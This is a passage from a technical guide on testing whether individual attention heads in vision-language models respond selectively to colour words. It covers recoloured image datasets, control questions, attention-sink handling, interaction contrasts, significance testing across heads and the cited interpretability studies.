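Golovanevsky and colleagues made pictures of this kind. They collected photographs of objects with a strong typical colour, such as strawberries, on white backgrounds. They then selected each object's pixels with a segmentation tool and changed the hue to an unlikely colour, keeping the texture and shading. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, has 575 originals and 575 recoloured versions. Three VLMs answered questions like "What color is this strawberry?" correctly for 82% to 84% of the recoloured pictures and 82% to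 87% of the originals. So these models mostly read the colour from the image, at least with one object on a plain background.

The picture influenced the models' answers even when the question wasn't about it. Asked "What color are most strawberries?", the models were right 84% to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 38% to 47% with a recoloured one, often because they gave the colour in the picture. Changing one word can therefore change what a question is about while the model still relies partly on the picture.

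*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these recoloured images and asks what colour the object is "here" and what colour it is "usually". It analyses only the cases where the model answers the first question with the shown colour and the second with the typical colour, which confirms that the model knows both. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) starts from 220 black-and-white object images and colours 199 of them in typical colours and 215 in atypical colours. An object with both versions provides the images for a four-cell design, and its shape is the same in each.

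Recolouring is the best way to turn one photograph into two cells, even for trains and boxes, which have no single typical colour. With a region-based model, the researcher should check that the detector returns the same bounding boxes for both versions, because a bounding box that moves or disappears would spoil the comparison of rows.

### Control pairs

A head may pass the test in all four cells without responding specifically to colour. Control pairs show how much its attention map changes when the colour word stays the same, or when no object in the image has the named colour.

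A paraphrase should preserve the preference for the matching object. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. The researchers replaced the internal states at the text positions and recorded whether the answers followed the information there or in the image positions. For "Where is the A in relation to the B?" on synthetic pictures, 98.0% of answers followed the text positions. For three other wordings, the share was between 86.5% and 97.0%, so the main route stayed the same but its share varied by more than ten points. Switching from multiple-choice to open answers changed the main route for one task, object recognition, which is another reason to keep the answer format fixed.

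Automatic synonym replacement produces poor paraphrases. Stoikou and colleagues replaced adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ViLT's accuracy on VQA-v2 fell from 75.1% to 56.9%. Its answer stayed the same when "small" became "little" but changed when "happy" became "felicitous". Replacing the verb in another question turned "Do you see any motorcycle helmets?" into "Do you understand any motorcycle helmets?". Paraphrases are better written by hand, and the researcher should check that the model's answer stays the same.

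The irrelevant word swap gives a baseline for how much any rewording changes the attention map. For example, changing "the blue box" to "that blue box" keeps the question's length, colour and answer the same. In a VLM with causal masking, the changed word must come before the colour word, or the baseline for the colour word's row will be zero.

The last control names a colour absent from the picture, such as green. A colour-selective head should then favour neither box. If it favours the red box for "green" as it does for "red", it is responding to the absence of the word "blue". The model may not detect that the colour is missing. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that VLMs often repeat a wrong number or colour from the prompt, and traces much of this to a few heads that help copy the prompt's words into the answer. Such a head could be strongly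 sensitive to the colour word without matching it to anything in the image.

### Eight questions for one picture

The set below uses the picture of cups and boxes, with one addition: the blue box is large and the red box is small.

| | Question | Answer | Compare with | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is to the left of the blue box? | A cup | 2 | A change caused by the answer or by an absent colour |
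| 2 | What is to the left of the red box? | A cup | 1 | The same, with the other box as the match |
| 3 | What is to the left of that blue box? | A cup | 1 | A change that any altered word would cause |
| 4 | The blue box has what on its left? | A cup | 1 and 5 | Dependence on one wording or on the position of the colour word |
| 5 | The red box has what on its left? | A cup | 2 and 4 | The same, for the other colour |
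| 6 | What is to the left of the green box? | None, as there is no green box | 1 and 2 | A response to any colour word, or to the mere absence of "blue" or "red" |
| 7 | What is to the left of the large box? | A cup | 1 | A response to any description that fits the box |
| 8 | Is there a cup to the left of the blue box? | Yes | 1 | Dependence on the open form of the question |

Question 7 addresses a confound that the two-train design doesn't remove, which is that the matching train is also the one the question is about. If a head attends to the large box as much for "large" as for "blue", it may be tracking whichever object the question refers to.

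Questions 1 and 2 fill only two of the four cells. Filling the other two requires a second picture in which the boxes swap colours and everything else stays the same. The large box is then red, so a head that matches colours should attend to it for question 2 instead of question 1. A head that has only learned to link "blue" with large boxes, or with the upper row, will still attend to it for question 1.

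## Extracting attention maps that can be compared

Even with well-chosen questions and pictures, a difference map can be misleading if the researcher subtracts the wrong rows or lines up the wrong columns. Extracting comparable maps is simpler with a region-based model because each box already stands for an object.

### From a region-based model

The researcher runs the object detector once per picture and gives the model the same boxes, in the same order, with both questions. As the model answers each question, the researcher saves the attention map of every cross-modal head. For "Is the train blue?", a full-size LXMERT head with objects as queries produces a table with 36 rows (one per box) and 7 columns (one per question position), and a head with words as queries produces one with 7 rows and 36 columns.

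Several boxes often surround the same train. When words are the queries, these boxes are columns of the attention map, and the researcher should add their weights. When objects are the queries, the boxes are rows, and the researcher should average them.

When words are the queries, the researcher also has to choose which word's row to use. The row for "blue" shows which boxes the colour word attends to. The row for the start marker, from which LXMERT produces its answer, shows which boxes the answer position attends to directly. LXMERT has no causal mask, so the representation of "blue" can already contain information about "train", whichever word comes first in the question.

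### Whose attention to read in a VLM

In a VLM, a single head's attention map covers the whole prompt. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of about 650 tokens, 576 of them from the image. The researcher has to find the image columns, choose a row and read that row's weights in those columns.

The colour word's row is the most direct place to look for a match between the word and the patches. But in "What is to the left of the blue box?", "blue" comes before "box" and can't attend to it. A head at "blue" could favour everything blue in the picture, but it has no information that the question is about a box. A head at "box" can use both words, so both rows are worth saving for questions of this form.

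The last token of the question can attend to the whole question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, used that token's row of the attention map for this reason. For a description that ended in a full stop, they used the full stop's row. However, a change in this row may come from the colour word, the object that the question now refers to, or the answer that the model is preparing.

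Bi and colleagues instead measured how much attention the answer token gave to the image, using counting questions whose answer is a single digit. Drawing a box around the relevant region hardly changed which heads attended to the image, but when the question named the object, additional heads attended to the image, such as head 12 of layer 30.

"The first answer token" can refer to two different rows of an attention map. A generative model computes its first answer word from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, which is often a marker that opens the model's turn. The row labelled with the answer word exists only after the model has generated that word, and it helps produce the next one. To examine attention at the step that generates "yes", the researcher needs the row for the last prompt position.

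That row can be uninformative even when the image matters. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 250 yes/no questions with the image first and blocked the last position from attending to the image in every layer. Accuracy did not change, but it fell by 5.6 points when they blocked attention to the question instead. The question tokens had probably already collected what the model needed from the image. Accuracy was only 58.8% to begin with, so it had little room to fall, but Kadir and Sonntag's results suggest the same explanation. The two sets of heads that their model needed most came from rankings based on the words of the request. The colour word or the noun after it is therefore the better default, with the last prompt position as a supplement.

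### Image first or question first

VLM training usually puts the system text first, then the image, then the question, as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes. Under a causal mask, this order determines where a difference can appear at all:

| Row | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| An image patch | Cannot read the colour word, so the difference is zero | Can read the colour word, so the row can differ |
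| The colour word | Can read the patches, so the row can differ | Cannot read the patches |
| The last prompt position | Can read both | Can read both |

With the image first, the rows for any words before the colour word must also be identical in the two runs. The researcher can use this to check the code. If the difference map has anything larger than rounding error in those rows, something else in the prompt has changed or the labels are wrong.

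Putting the question before the image restores a map like that of LV_1_0, in which image patches attend to the colour word. This map is harder to interpret because the question also changes the patches' hidden states, so both their queries and their keys can differ between the runs.

Question-first prompts also make most models worse at the task. Abhinandan and colleagues tested five VLMs on NaturalBench, using its strictest score. Moving the question in front of the image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 35.1% to 27.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 27.7% to 10.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything, while Gemma-3-27B scored about the same either way. Asking the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss. A researcher who wants to see image patches attend to the colour word can use this arrangement, provided they change the colour in both copies of the question.

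### Colour words that split into several tokens

Colour words with equal token counts aren't always available. A tokenizer might keep "red" whole but split "turquoise" into three pieces. When other tokens attend to "turquoise", its pieces are columns of the attention map, and the researcher should add their weights. When "turquoise" attends to other tokens, its pieces are rows that each sum to 1, so adding them would give a total of 3. In a causal model, the last piece's row is a sensible choice because only that piece can attend to the whole word. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) instead averages the rows of all the tokens in a phrase before comparing the result with an object's outline.

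Each remaining word then has to be matched with the same word in the other run, "box" with "box", because their position numbers no longer agree. This makes the subtraction possible but doesn't make the two runs equivalent. The extra pieces take a share of the attention in every later row, and they push later words further from the image, which can also change the scores.

### From patches to objects

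To measure how much attention a box or a train receives, the researcher lays its outline over the grid of image tokens and adds up the attention weights inside it. A token that lies half inside the outline can contribute half its weight. An exact mask is better than a rectangle, since a rectangle around a train also includes sky and platform. If the model's image processor resizes, crops or pads the picture, the mask has to go through the same steps.

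Large objects receive more attention just because they cover more tokens. Suppose a train covers 96 of 576 tokens and receives 30% of the attention on the image, while a signal covers 6 tokens and receives 5%. Evenly spread attention would give the train 16.7% and the signal 1.0%. Dividing by these even shares shows that the train receives 1.8 times its share and the signal 4.8 times. This correction is the same in both runs for one object in one picture, so it can't change the sign of a difference between them, but it matters when comparing objects or pictures.

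Some models cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately, so it is hard to trace a box to its tokens. For this reason, Bi and colleagues left out the measurement inside the box for LLaVA-1.6. A model with a single fixed grid is easier to start with.

### One head, an average or a rollout

Many published maps are averages over heads. Averaging can hide exactly the effect that the colour test looks for. In this invented case, two heads read from the blue box:

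| | Weight on the blue box when the question names "blue" | Weight on the blue box when it names "red" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Head 1 puts more attention on the box with the named colour, and head 2 puts less. Both respond strongly to the colour word, but their average doesn't change. Even when no other head offsets it, a change in one head is hard to see after averaging. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a change of 0.30 in one head becomes 0.009 in the average for its layer and 0.0003 in the average for the model.

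Kang and colleagues found the average map of LLaVA-1.5-7B sparse and noisy, while single heads such as head 24 of layer 14 repeatedly picked out the object in the description. They show this contrast in example pictures, but they tested the single heads on a large scale. For each of 1,000 image-text pairs, they took the heads that put a total weight of at least 0.24 on the image (a threshold set for this model) and selected the ten whose high-weight patches formed the fewest scattered clusters. They then ranked the heads by how often each was selected. Boxes made from the combined maps of three top-ranked heads scored 86.5 on the validation set of RefCOCO, a benchmark for finding described objects, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, which was trained to produce boxes. These heads are good candidates for a colour test, but the ranking rewards compact attention, so it would miss a head that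 spreads its weight over several blue objects.

An average can still be useful for questions about the model as a whole. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines attention over all heads and layers to show which parts of a chart a model attends to for each answer token. It reports that a deletion test supports these maps as a guide to the model's behaviour. The maps can't show which head tracks a colour, because they combine all the heads.

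Attention rollout, the method behind the percentages for open and yes/no questions in the previous section, follows information through several layers. Fan and colleagues start from

$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}$$

where *W* is the attention map of layer ℓ, *I* is the identity matrix and *R* begins as *I*. The identity matrix represents the part of each hidden state that passes through the layer unchanged. Suppose that "box" puts 0.5 of its attention on the blue patches in one layer, and the last position puts 0.4 on "box" in the next. After halving, these become 0.25 and 0.20, and their product credits the patches with 0.05 by this route, even if the last position never read them directly. Fan and colleagues also correct for a bias that the causal mask introduces and rescale each row to sum to 1.

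Rollout needs one map per layer, so the researcher first has to merge the heads, usually by averaging. This would cancel out the two heads in the table before the multiplication. Rollout also weights attention and identity equally by convention, and its product ignores the value vectors. The test should therefore use individual heads. Rollout is better suited to checking whether the image reaches the answer at all.

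### Attention sinks

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the word "knife" and the word "cup" both give high weight to the same few irrelevant patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, traced these visual attention sinks to the patches' hidden states. A few fixed entries in those states are enormous, and they are the same entries that are enormous at the start token, a well-known sink in language models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are numbers 1415 and 2533. The test for a sink is

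$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} \geq 20$$

where *x* is the hidden state entering the layer, *D* is its length and *D*<sub>sink</sub> is the set of special entries. The denominator is the typical size of an entry, so an entry of 60 in a vector with a typical size of 2 gives 30 and marks a sink.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. Performance on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, barely changed, but it fell clearly when they blocked the same number of random patches. They acknowledge that they drew new random patches in every layer, which makes the comparison rough. The vectors that heads copied into the text positions were also much smaller from the sinks than from other patches, which supports the result. Checking whether a patch is in the background is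 a poor substitute for the test, because 90.5% of sinks in the Pascal-VOC photographs were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all patches.

To remove the sinks from a map, the researcher deletes their columns and divides each remaining weight by the total that is left:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m \notin S} \alpha_{im}}$$

where *S* is the set of sinks. Changing only a sink's score preserves the ratios among the other tokens, as *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes, so this step cancels any change that comes from the sink's score alone. Take an invented row in which the sink rises from 0.60 to 0.70 when "blue" becomes "red":

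| | Raw weight, "blue" | Raw weight, "red" | Renormalised, "blue" | Renormalised, "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | 0.70 | removed | removed |
| Blue box | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Red box | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All other patches | 0.26 | 0.195 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

After renormalising, the difference map is zero everywhere. The raw difference map looks like colour matching because the blue box loses attention when the question stops naming blue. The red box also loses attention in the raw map, a warning sign that readers would miss if they looked only at the blue box.

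Renormalising also enlarges real differences, sometimes far too much. If the sink holds 0.60 of the attention in both runs and the weight on the blue box falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the change grows from 0.06 to 0.15. If the sink holds 0.98, a change of only 0.003 also becomes 0.15, although the head puts almost no weight on the box in either run. The total weight outside the sinks should therefore appear beside every renormalised map.

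Both runs must use the same set *S*, which the test above guarantees for the patches in an image-first prompt.

The test doesn't work for every model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of detecting sinks in ten VLMs. The size of the hidden state, which is similar to Kang and colleagues' measure, worked for the larger Qwen3-VL models but not reliably for Gemma-4. Only one measure separated sinks from other patches in all seven models with strong sinks. It subtracts the average image key from each patch's key and from the text sink's key, then compares the directions of the two results.

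In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four sink patches per picture held 66% of the attention on the image at layer 30 of 36. Zhang and colleagues edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention. The model gave the same answer 99% of the time, but the most-attended patch now lay on the relevant object in 47% of pictures instead of none. The object rose in rank because the sinks' weight had gone back to the text sink, not because the object had gained attention. In Gemma-4, by contrast, the sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and removing them changed the output, so deleting them from a map would hide information that the model uses.

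Sinks also affect which layers are worth searching. Without any editing, the most-attended patch in Qwen3-VL-8B was on the object in 80% of pictures at the best layer, which was around the middle of the model, and in none at layer 30. *SAGE* (2026) finds that early and late layers attend to the same regions whatever the prompt, while middle layers respond to it. A search limited to the last few layers could easily miss a colour head.

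### When the weights are not available

Fast attention code usually computes a head's output in small blocks without storing the full table of attention weights, so it can't return them. Researchers usually switch to a slower "eager" implementation, as a script in the forum thread *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5* does. They should then check that the model still gives the same answers.

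Memory becomes a problem with large pictures. The high-resolution pictures that Zhang and colleagues used each take up about 12,400 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so one head's map has over 150 million cells and needs about 300 megabytes at two bytes per cell. A colour test needs only a few rows of the map, so it takes less memory to save the queries at those positions and all the keys, after the model has added position information, and compute the softmax separately.

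Most layers in Gemma-4 let each position attend to only a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so a question token may be unable to attend to part of a large image. A zero in that part of the token's attention row results from the layer's design and is not evidence about whether the head tracks colour.

Closed models can't be tested this way because their providers return text without attention weights. A model's written description of where it attended can't replace a head's attention map.

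## Measuring whether the change follows the named attribute

Once the two maps line up, subtracting one from the other identifies the heads with the largest differences. Those heads are sensitive to the colour word, but a large difference doesn't show that the change is related to the colours in the picture.

Suppose a picture shows a blue box and a red box, and a region-based model uses the boxes as queries. (The weights here and in the next table are invented.) When the question changes from "blue" to "red", the blue box's weight on the colour word falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and the red box's falls from 0.62 to 0.31. Like head A in the first section, this head gives "blue" more weight than "red" whatever the colour of the box. The blue box's weights alone would have looked like colour matching.

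### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast is the change for the blue box minus the change for the red box:

$$C = (w_{\text{B,blue}} - w_{\text{B,red}}) - (w_{\text{R,blue}} - w_{\text{R,red}})$$

Here *w*<sub>B,red</sub>, for example, is the weight between the blue box and the colour word when the question names red.

| | Blue box to "blue" | Blue box to "red" | Red box to "blue" | Red box to "red" | Contrast |
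|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that matches colours | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Head that prefers the word "blue" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

In the matching head, the blue box's weight falls by 0.60 and the red box's weight rises by 0.52, so the contrast is 1.12. In the other head, the blue box's weight falls by 0.30, but the red box's weight falls by about the same amount, so the contrast is almost zero.

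This works because each weight can be written as a sum of four parts: a constant, a part that depends only on the box, a part that depends only on the word, and an extra amount *g* when the box and the word match. The first three parts cancel in the subtraction, which leaves *C* = 2*g*. The contrast can range from −2 to 2. A clearly negative value means the head gives less weight to the box with the named colour. Such a head also responds to the match, so the test should allow for both signs.

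A head can still score well on a single picture without tracking colour. For example, a head that links "blue" with upper boxes and "red" with lower ones might score 0.80 when the blue box is the upper one. If the boxes swap colours, as in the four-cell design, the same head would score −0.80, so its average over the two pictures would be zero.

The question is still about the box with the named colour, so the researcher should also compute the contrast for "large" and "small", as with question 7 above.

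### The contrast in a VLM

In a VLM that places the image before the text, the four weights come from the same text row in both runs. The formula stays the same, but the total weight on the image can differ between the runs, and this difference alone can produce a contrast.

In the invented attention-sink example from the previous section, the blue box's weight fell from 0.10 to 0.075 and the red box's from 0.04 to 0.03, only because a sink took more of the attention. The contrast is 0.025 − 0.010 = 0.015, although nothing in the head responded to colour. Taking logarithms removes this error:

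$$L = \ln \frac{w_{\text{B,blue}} \; w_{\text{R,red}}}{w_{\text{B,red}} \; w_{\text{R,blue}}}$$

Each run contributes one weight to the numerator and one to the denominator, so the softmax total for that run cancels. In the sink example, the fraction is 1 and *L* is zero.

The disadvantage of logarithms is that they don't reflect the absolute amount of attention. A fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the first head hardly attends to the box. It is safest to report both the logarithmic change and the raw change.

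### Testing the contrast over many pictures

The next step is to average the contrast over many pictures, counting each picture and its recoloured version as one observation. Overlapping boxes or neighbouring patches in the same picture are not separate observations. If the contrasts have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.80, the standard error of the mean is 0.08 with 100 pictures and 0.04 with 400.

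To find what averages could occur by chance, the researcher randomly decides for each picture whether to swap the labels "blue box" and "red box". Swapping them reverses the sign of that picture's contrast. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of averages expected from a head whose attention does not depend on the boxes' colours. The head passes a 5% test if fewer than 5% of the shuffled averages are at least as far from zero as the real one.

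With enough pictures, even a trivial contrast will pass this test, so the researcher also needs a baseline from the control pairs. The researcher calculates the contrast for a control pair, such as "the blue box" and "that blue box", in the same way, with the two wordings in place of the two colours. If such pairs typically give contrasts of up to 0.05 in either direction, a colour contrast of 0.06 is hardly worth pursuing, however reliable it is.

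An untrained network provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which then-standard brain-scan analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It warns that many methods of explaining neural networks can likewise produce plausible results when the weights are random, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

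A head with random weights could also pass the colour test by chance. It gives each combination of colour word and patch colour an arbitrary score that stays much the same from picture to picture. The contrast for blue and red could therefore be reliably different from zero over thousands of pictures, and it would be positive in about half of such heads. Testing more colours, rather than more pictures, would make a chance pass less likely. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the probability that all three pairings of red, blue and green give a positive contrast is about 0.19, and each further colour lowers it.

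### Correcting for the number of heads

VisQA displays 136 attention maps for each question. If none of the heads tracked colour, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance (136 × 0.05 = 6.8). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, about 51 would pass.

Searching for heads by eye has the same problem, even though nobody calculates a probability. In VisQA, a user can click on one cell of an attention map, such as the one that links a train to "blue", and the tool highlights the heads in which that cell has a high weight. Jaunet and colleagues offer this as a way to find heads with an expected association. It is useful for finding candidates, but a head found this way will show the association in that picture whether or not it does so in others.

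The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of heads, which gives 0.00037 for VisQA and 0.00005 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 15 pictures there are 32,768 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 32,768, or 0.00006. This is above the LLaVA threshold, so the test needs at least 16 pictures for any LLaVA head to pass, and in practice many more.

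Bonferroni's correction can be too strict when many heads behave alike. An alternative is to apply each shuffle to all the heads at once, divide each head's average by its standard error, and record only the largest result. A head passes if its value without shuffling exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Testing fewer heads also helps. Only 40 of VisQA's 136 heads connect words and objects directly, so testing just those reduces the expected number of false positives from seven to two. The researcher has to choose them before seeing the results.

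### Confirming the heads on new material

Choosing the heads with the largest contrasts exaggerates their effect, because some of those contrasts are large by chance. Suppose that none of LLaVA's 1,024 heads responds to colour and that each head's average contrast has a standard error of 0.04. The highest average would still be about 0.13. On a new set of pictures, the expected average for that same head would be zero.

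The researcher should choose the heads on one set, fix the list, and measure them again on another. The second set should contain new colours, objects and wordings, and the researcher should report the result for each separately, because a head may depend on any one of them.

Bi and colleagues found that attention patterns can differ considerably between datasets. On their main set of counting questions, attention to the image kept changing through the middle layers. On POPE and MMBench, two other sets of questions about images, distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers. They suggest that the model reaches its answer earlier on these easier questions and then needs the image less. A head that looks inactive on easy questions might therefore be active on harder ones.

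Their measurements also show that a list of heads doesn't apply to an unrelated model. The scores of corresponding heads correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between model families.

### Attention to the object in the question

Most published measurements in VLMs concern objects, not attributes. Many use an attention ratio, which divides the attention inside the box around the relevant object by the average attention inside other boxes of the same size. If the relevant box receives 12% of the attention on the image and the other boxes average 4%, the ratio is 3.

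Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for VLMs, which they call multimodal large language models (MLLMs), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. They averaged the attention of the token that starts the answer over the heads in each layer, then divided it by the attention when the prompt asked only for a general description of the image. This division reduces the influence of attention sinks. They tested four models on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. The ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

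*ConFoThinking* (2026) reports a similar result for two newer systems, Pixel Reasoner and Qwen3-VL with a zoom tool. When the final answer was wrong, the layers that combine image and text still gave more attention to the correct region than to the one the system had selected. Attention could drift away from the correct region again in the late layers. A high ratio therefore does not mean that the model has answered correctly.

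Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, a study of prompts that contain several questions about the same image. When questions were asked alone, the ratio ranged from 1.75 in Gemma-4-E2B to 4.01 in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B across 14 models. They measured attention at the last token of the question, used random boxes that did not overlap the target as the reference, and averaged the ratio over layers. The measurements covered 1,356 questions with a marked target (fewer in some layers of the two smallest Gemma models).

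Random boxes are a fairly weak baseline. Many will fall on sky, grass or wall, so a head that attends to any conspicuous object would have a ratio above 1 whatever the question was. Another object in the same picture would be a better reference. The interaction contrast is a stricter test because it compares the same object when the question names its colour and when it names a different colour.

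Guo and colleagues also found that Gemma-4-E2B's ratio rose from 1.75 to 2.73 when other questions about the picture came first. When the earlier questions were arithmetic and word puzzles instead, the ratio still rose to 2.38, so almost two thirds of the increase occurred without any extra question about the picture. Without this control, the whole increase might have been taken as evidence that the earlier questions helped the model locate things in the image. In the five Qwen3-VL models, by contrast, questions about the picture raised the ratio while puzzles lowered it slightly.

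Some of the benefit came from the image. When Guo and colleagues stopped the earlier questions from attending to it, the ratio on the current question fell in all 14 models, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points.

None of this tests a named colour. The full set of 1,597 questions includes 304 about colour, but each lists eleven colours for the model to choose one from.

The ratio also doesn't measure how attention is spread inside the box, as *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) points out. A ratio of 3 for a train could come from even attention to the whole train or from attention to a single patch on its front. In every medical VLM the study tested, attention matched the annotated region much less well on medical images than on ordinary photographs, which is another reason to confirm heads on the kind of image the application uses.

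Measurements of single heads also mostly concern objects. Kang and colleagues chose heads for compact attention, without using the annotated outlines, and then found that attention from the most frequently selected heads also tended to overlap most with the described object. This is a stronger check than if they had selected the heads by overlap. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) selected heads by the effect of intervening on them and then examined their attention. Just before the model described an object's colour and shape, the five strongest "feature retrieval" heads attended mainly to that object's patches. These heads find the object whose features the model is about to name, which is different from finding an object because its colour matches a word in the question.

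### Which words move the attention

Bi and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a count: "How many objects are there?", "How many people are in the picture?" and "How many beings are there?". They averaged each head's attention to the image over 5,700 examples in several versions of LLaVA. Naming the object activated additional heads, but a broader word such as "beings" had little effect.

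This is evidence that some heads are sensitive to an object's name, but it doesn't establish that they are selective, because a head could attend more to the image as a whole when the question contains a familiar noun. The three questions also differ in more than one word. To test selectivity for objects, the researcher would need pictures that contain, say, both people and dogs, and would compute the contrast with "people" and "dogs" in place of the two colours.

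In 2022, Sikarwar and Kreiman tested the influence of different words more directly in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*. They compared the attention of ViLBERT, a region-based model, with human attention maps, which recorded where people clicked to sharpen a blurred picture while answering a question about it. They averaged ViLBERT's attention over all eight heads in a layer and all the words in the question, laid the result over a 14 × 14 grid, and ranked the squares by weight.

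Over 1,374 questions, ViLBERT's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.434, while different people's rankings correlated with each other at 0.618. The two older models of Yang and Lu described earlier reached only about 0.25. At first sight, ViLBERT seems to have learned to use the question to attend to roughly the right parts of the image.

As a control, Sikarwar and Kreiman paired each picture with an unrelated question. The correlation between the models' attention and people's dropped in the later layers but stayed well above chance, and it was even higher than the older models had achieved with the correct question. Much of the agreement must therefore come from the picture. People and models both tend to attend to conspicuous objects, and people often ask about those objects.

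They also shuffled the words, so that "What color is the floor?" became "Is color floor what the?". Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 60.2%, but the attention maps remained almost as similar to the human ones as before. When they removed one class of words at a time, nouns mattered most, followed by prepositions and pronouns. Removing adjectives, the class that includes "blue" and "red", had little effect.

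Sikarwar and Kreiman conclude that key nouns guide attention and that the meaning of the question as a whole contributes little. For colour words, their result is weak evidence against tracking, because the study did not select pictures in which the adjective was needed to identify the object. If a picture has only one train, removing "blue" from "the blue train" shouldn't change where attention goes. Averaging over heads could also have hidden a few that responded to the adjective. The two-box pictures avoid the first problem, and computing the contrast for each head avoids the second.

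### Attention from the attribute word

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) made the measurement closest to the colour test. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, and listed all the possible values in the question. For example, a question about a traffic light offered purple, white, red and eight other colours, in random order. They measured how strongly each colour word attended to the traffic light.

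To allow for the object's size, they divided the attention inside its outline by the number of patches there, and did the same outside. With these two densities, the score for one word in one head is

$$p = \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the word's attention is equally dense inside and outside the object, and a higher score means that it is denser inside. For example, densities of 0.006 inside and 0.002 outside give a score of 0.75. Veikherman and colleagues combined the heads in each layer into one number, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers from all the layers to predict whether the object had the attribute that the word named.

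They report the result as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct case higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.81–0.83 | 0.82 |
| Material | 0.75–0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.67–0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Object | 1.00 | 0.96 |

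The ranges cover two versions of the classifier, one shared by all values of an attribute and one trained separately for each value. In both models, attention from a colour word contains information about whether the object has that colour, with less information for material and less still for shape.

The much higher figures for objects come from an easier task. For objects, the classifier had to distinguish the density inside the object's outline from the density outside it, using attention from the object's name. For attributes, it had to distinguish a correct value from an incorrect one, when both words might attend to the same object. The gap between 0.82 and 0.96 therefore doesn't measure how much better the models link objects than colours.

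Listing all the colours after the object's name helps separate attention to the colour from attention to the object. Information about the name is available at every colour word, so a general tendency to attend to the named object should affect all of them. Any remaining difference between "red" and "green" is more likely to concern the colour itself. The photographs still leave other explanations open. If most of the green things in them are plants, a head that links the word "green" to leaves would help the classifier without responding to their colour.

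Veikherman and colleagues combined the heads within each layer, so their AUC doesn't identify a single head that tracks colour. The same kind of prompt could be used to look for one, with a picture of a blue box and a red box. One run would give the attention from "blue" and "red" to both boxes, which is enough for the contrast. The order of the colours would have to vary, as it did in their questions, because the second colour word can attend to the first.

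## Intervening on the head

A head that passes the contrast on new pictures is selective, but the model's answer may still not depend on what the head copies. To test this, the researcher disturbs the head while the model answers a question and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the head matches colours.

### Questions that suit an intervention

The best pairs of questions for comparing attention maps had the same answer, but an intervention needs pairs with different answers because the researcher now measures the model's answer. The pictures with a cup to the left of one box and a plate to the left of the other supply such pairs. If the cup is next to the blue box, the answer to "What is to the left of the blue box?" is "a cup", and changing "blue" to "red" makes it "a plate". The model should answer both questions correctly before the researcher intervenes on the head.

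Each pair also needs a control question that doesn't depend on colour. If the blue box is the large one, "What is to the left of the large box?" has the same answer as "What is to the left of the blue box?" Disabling a head that tracks colour should affect the model's response to the question about the blue box but not to the one about the large box.

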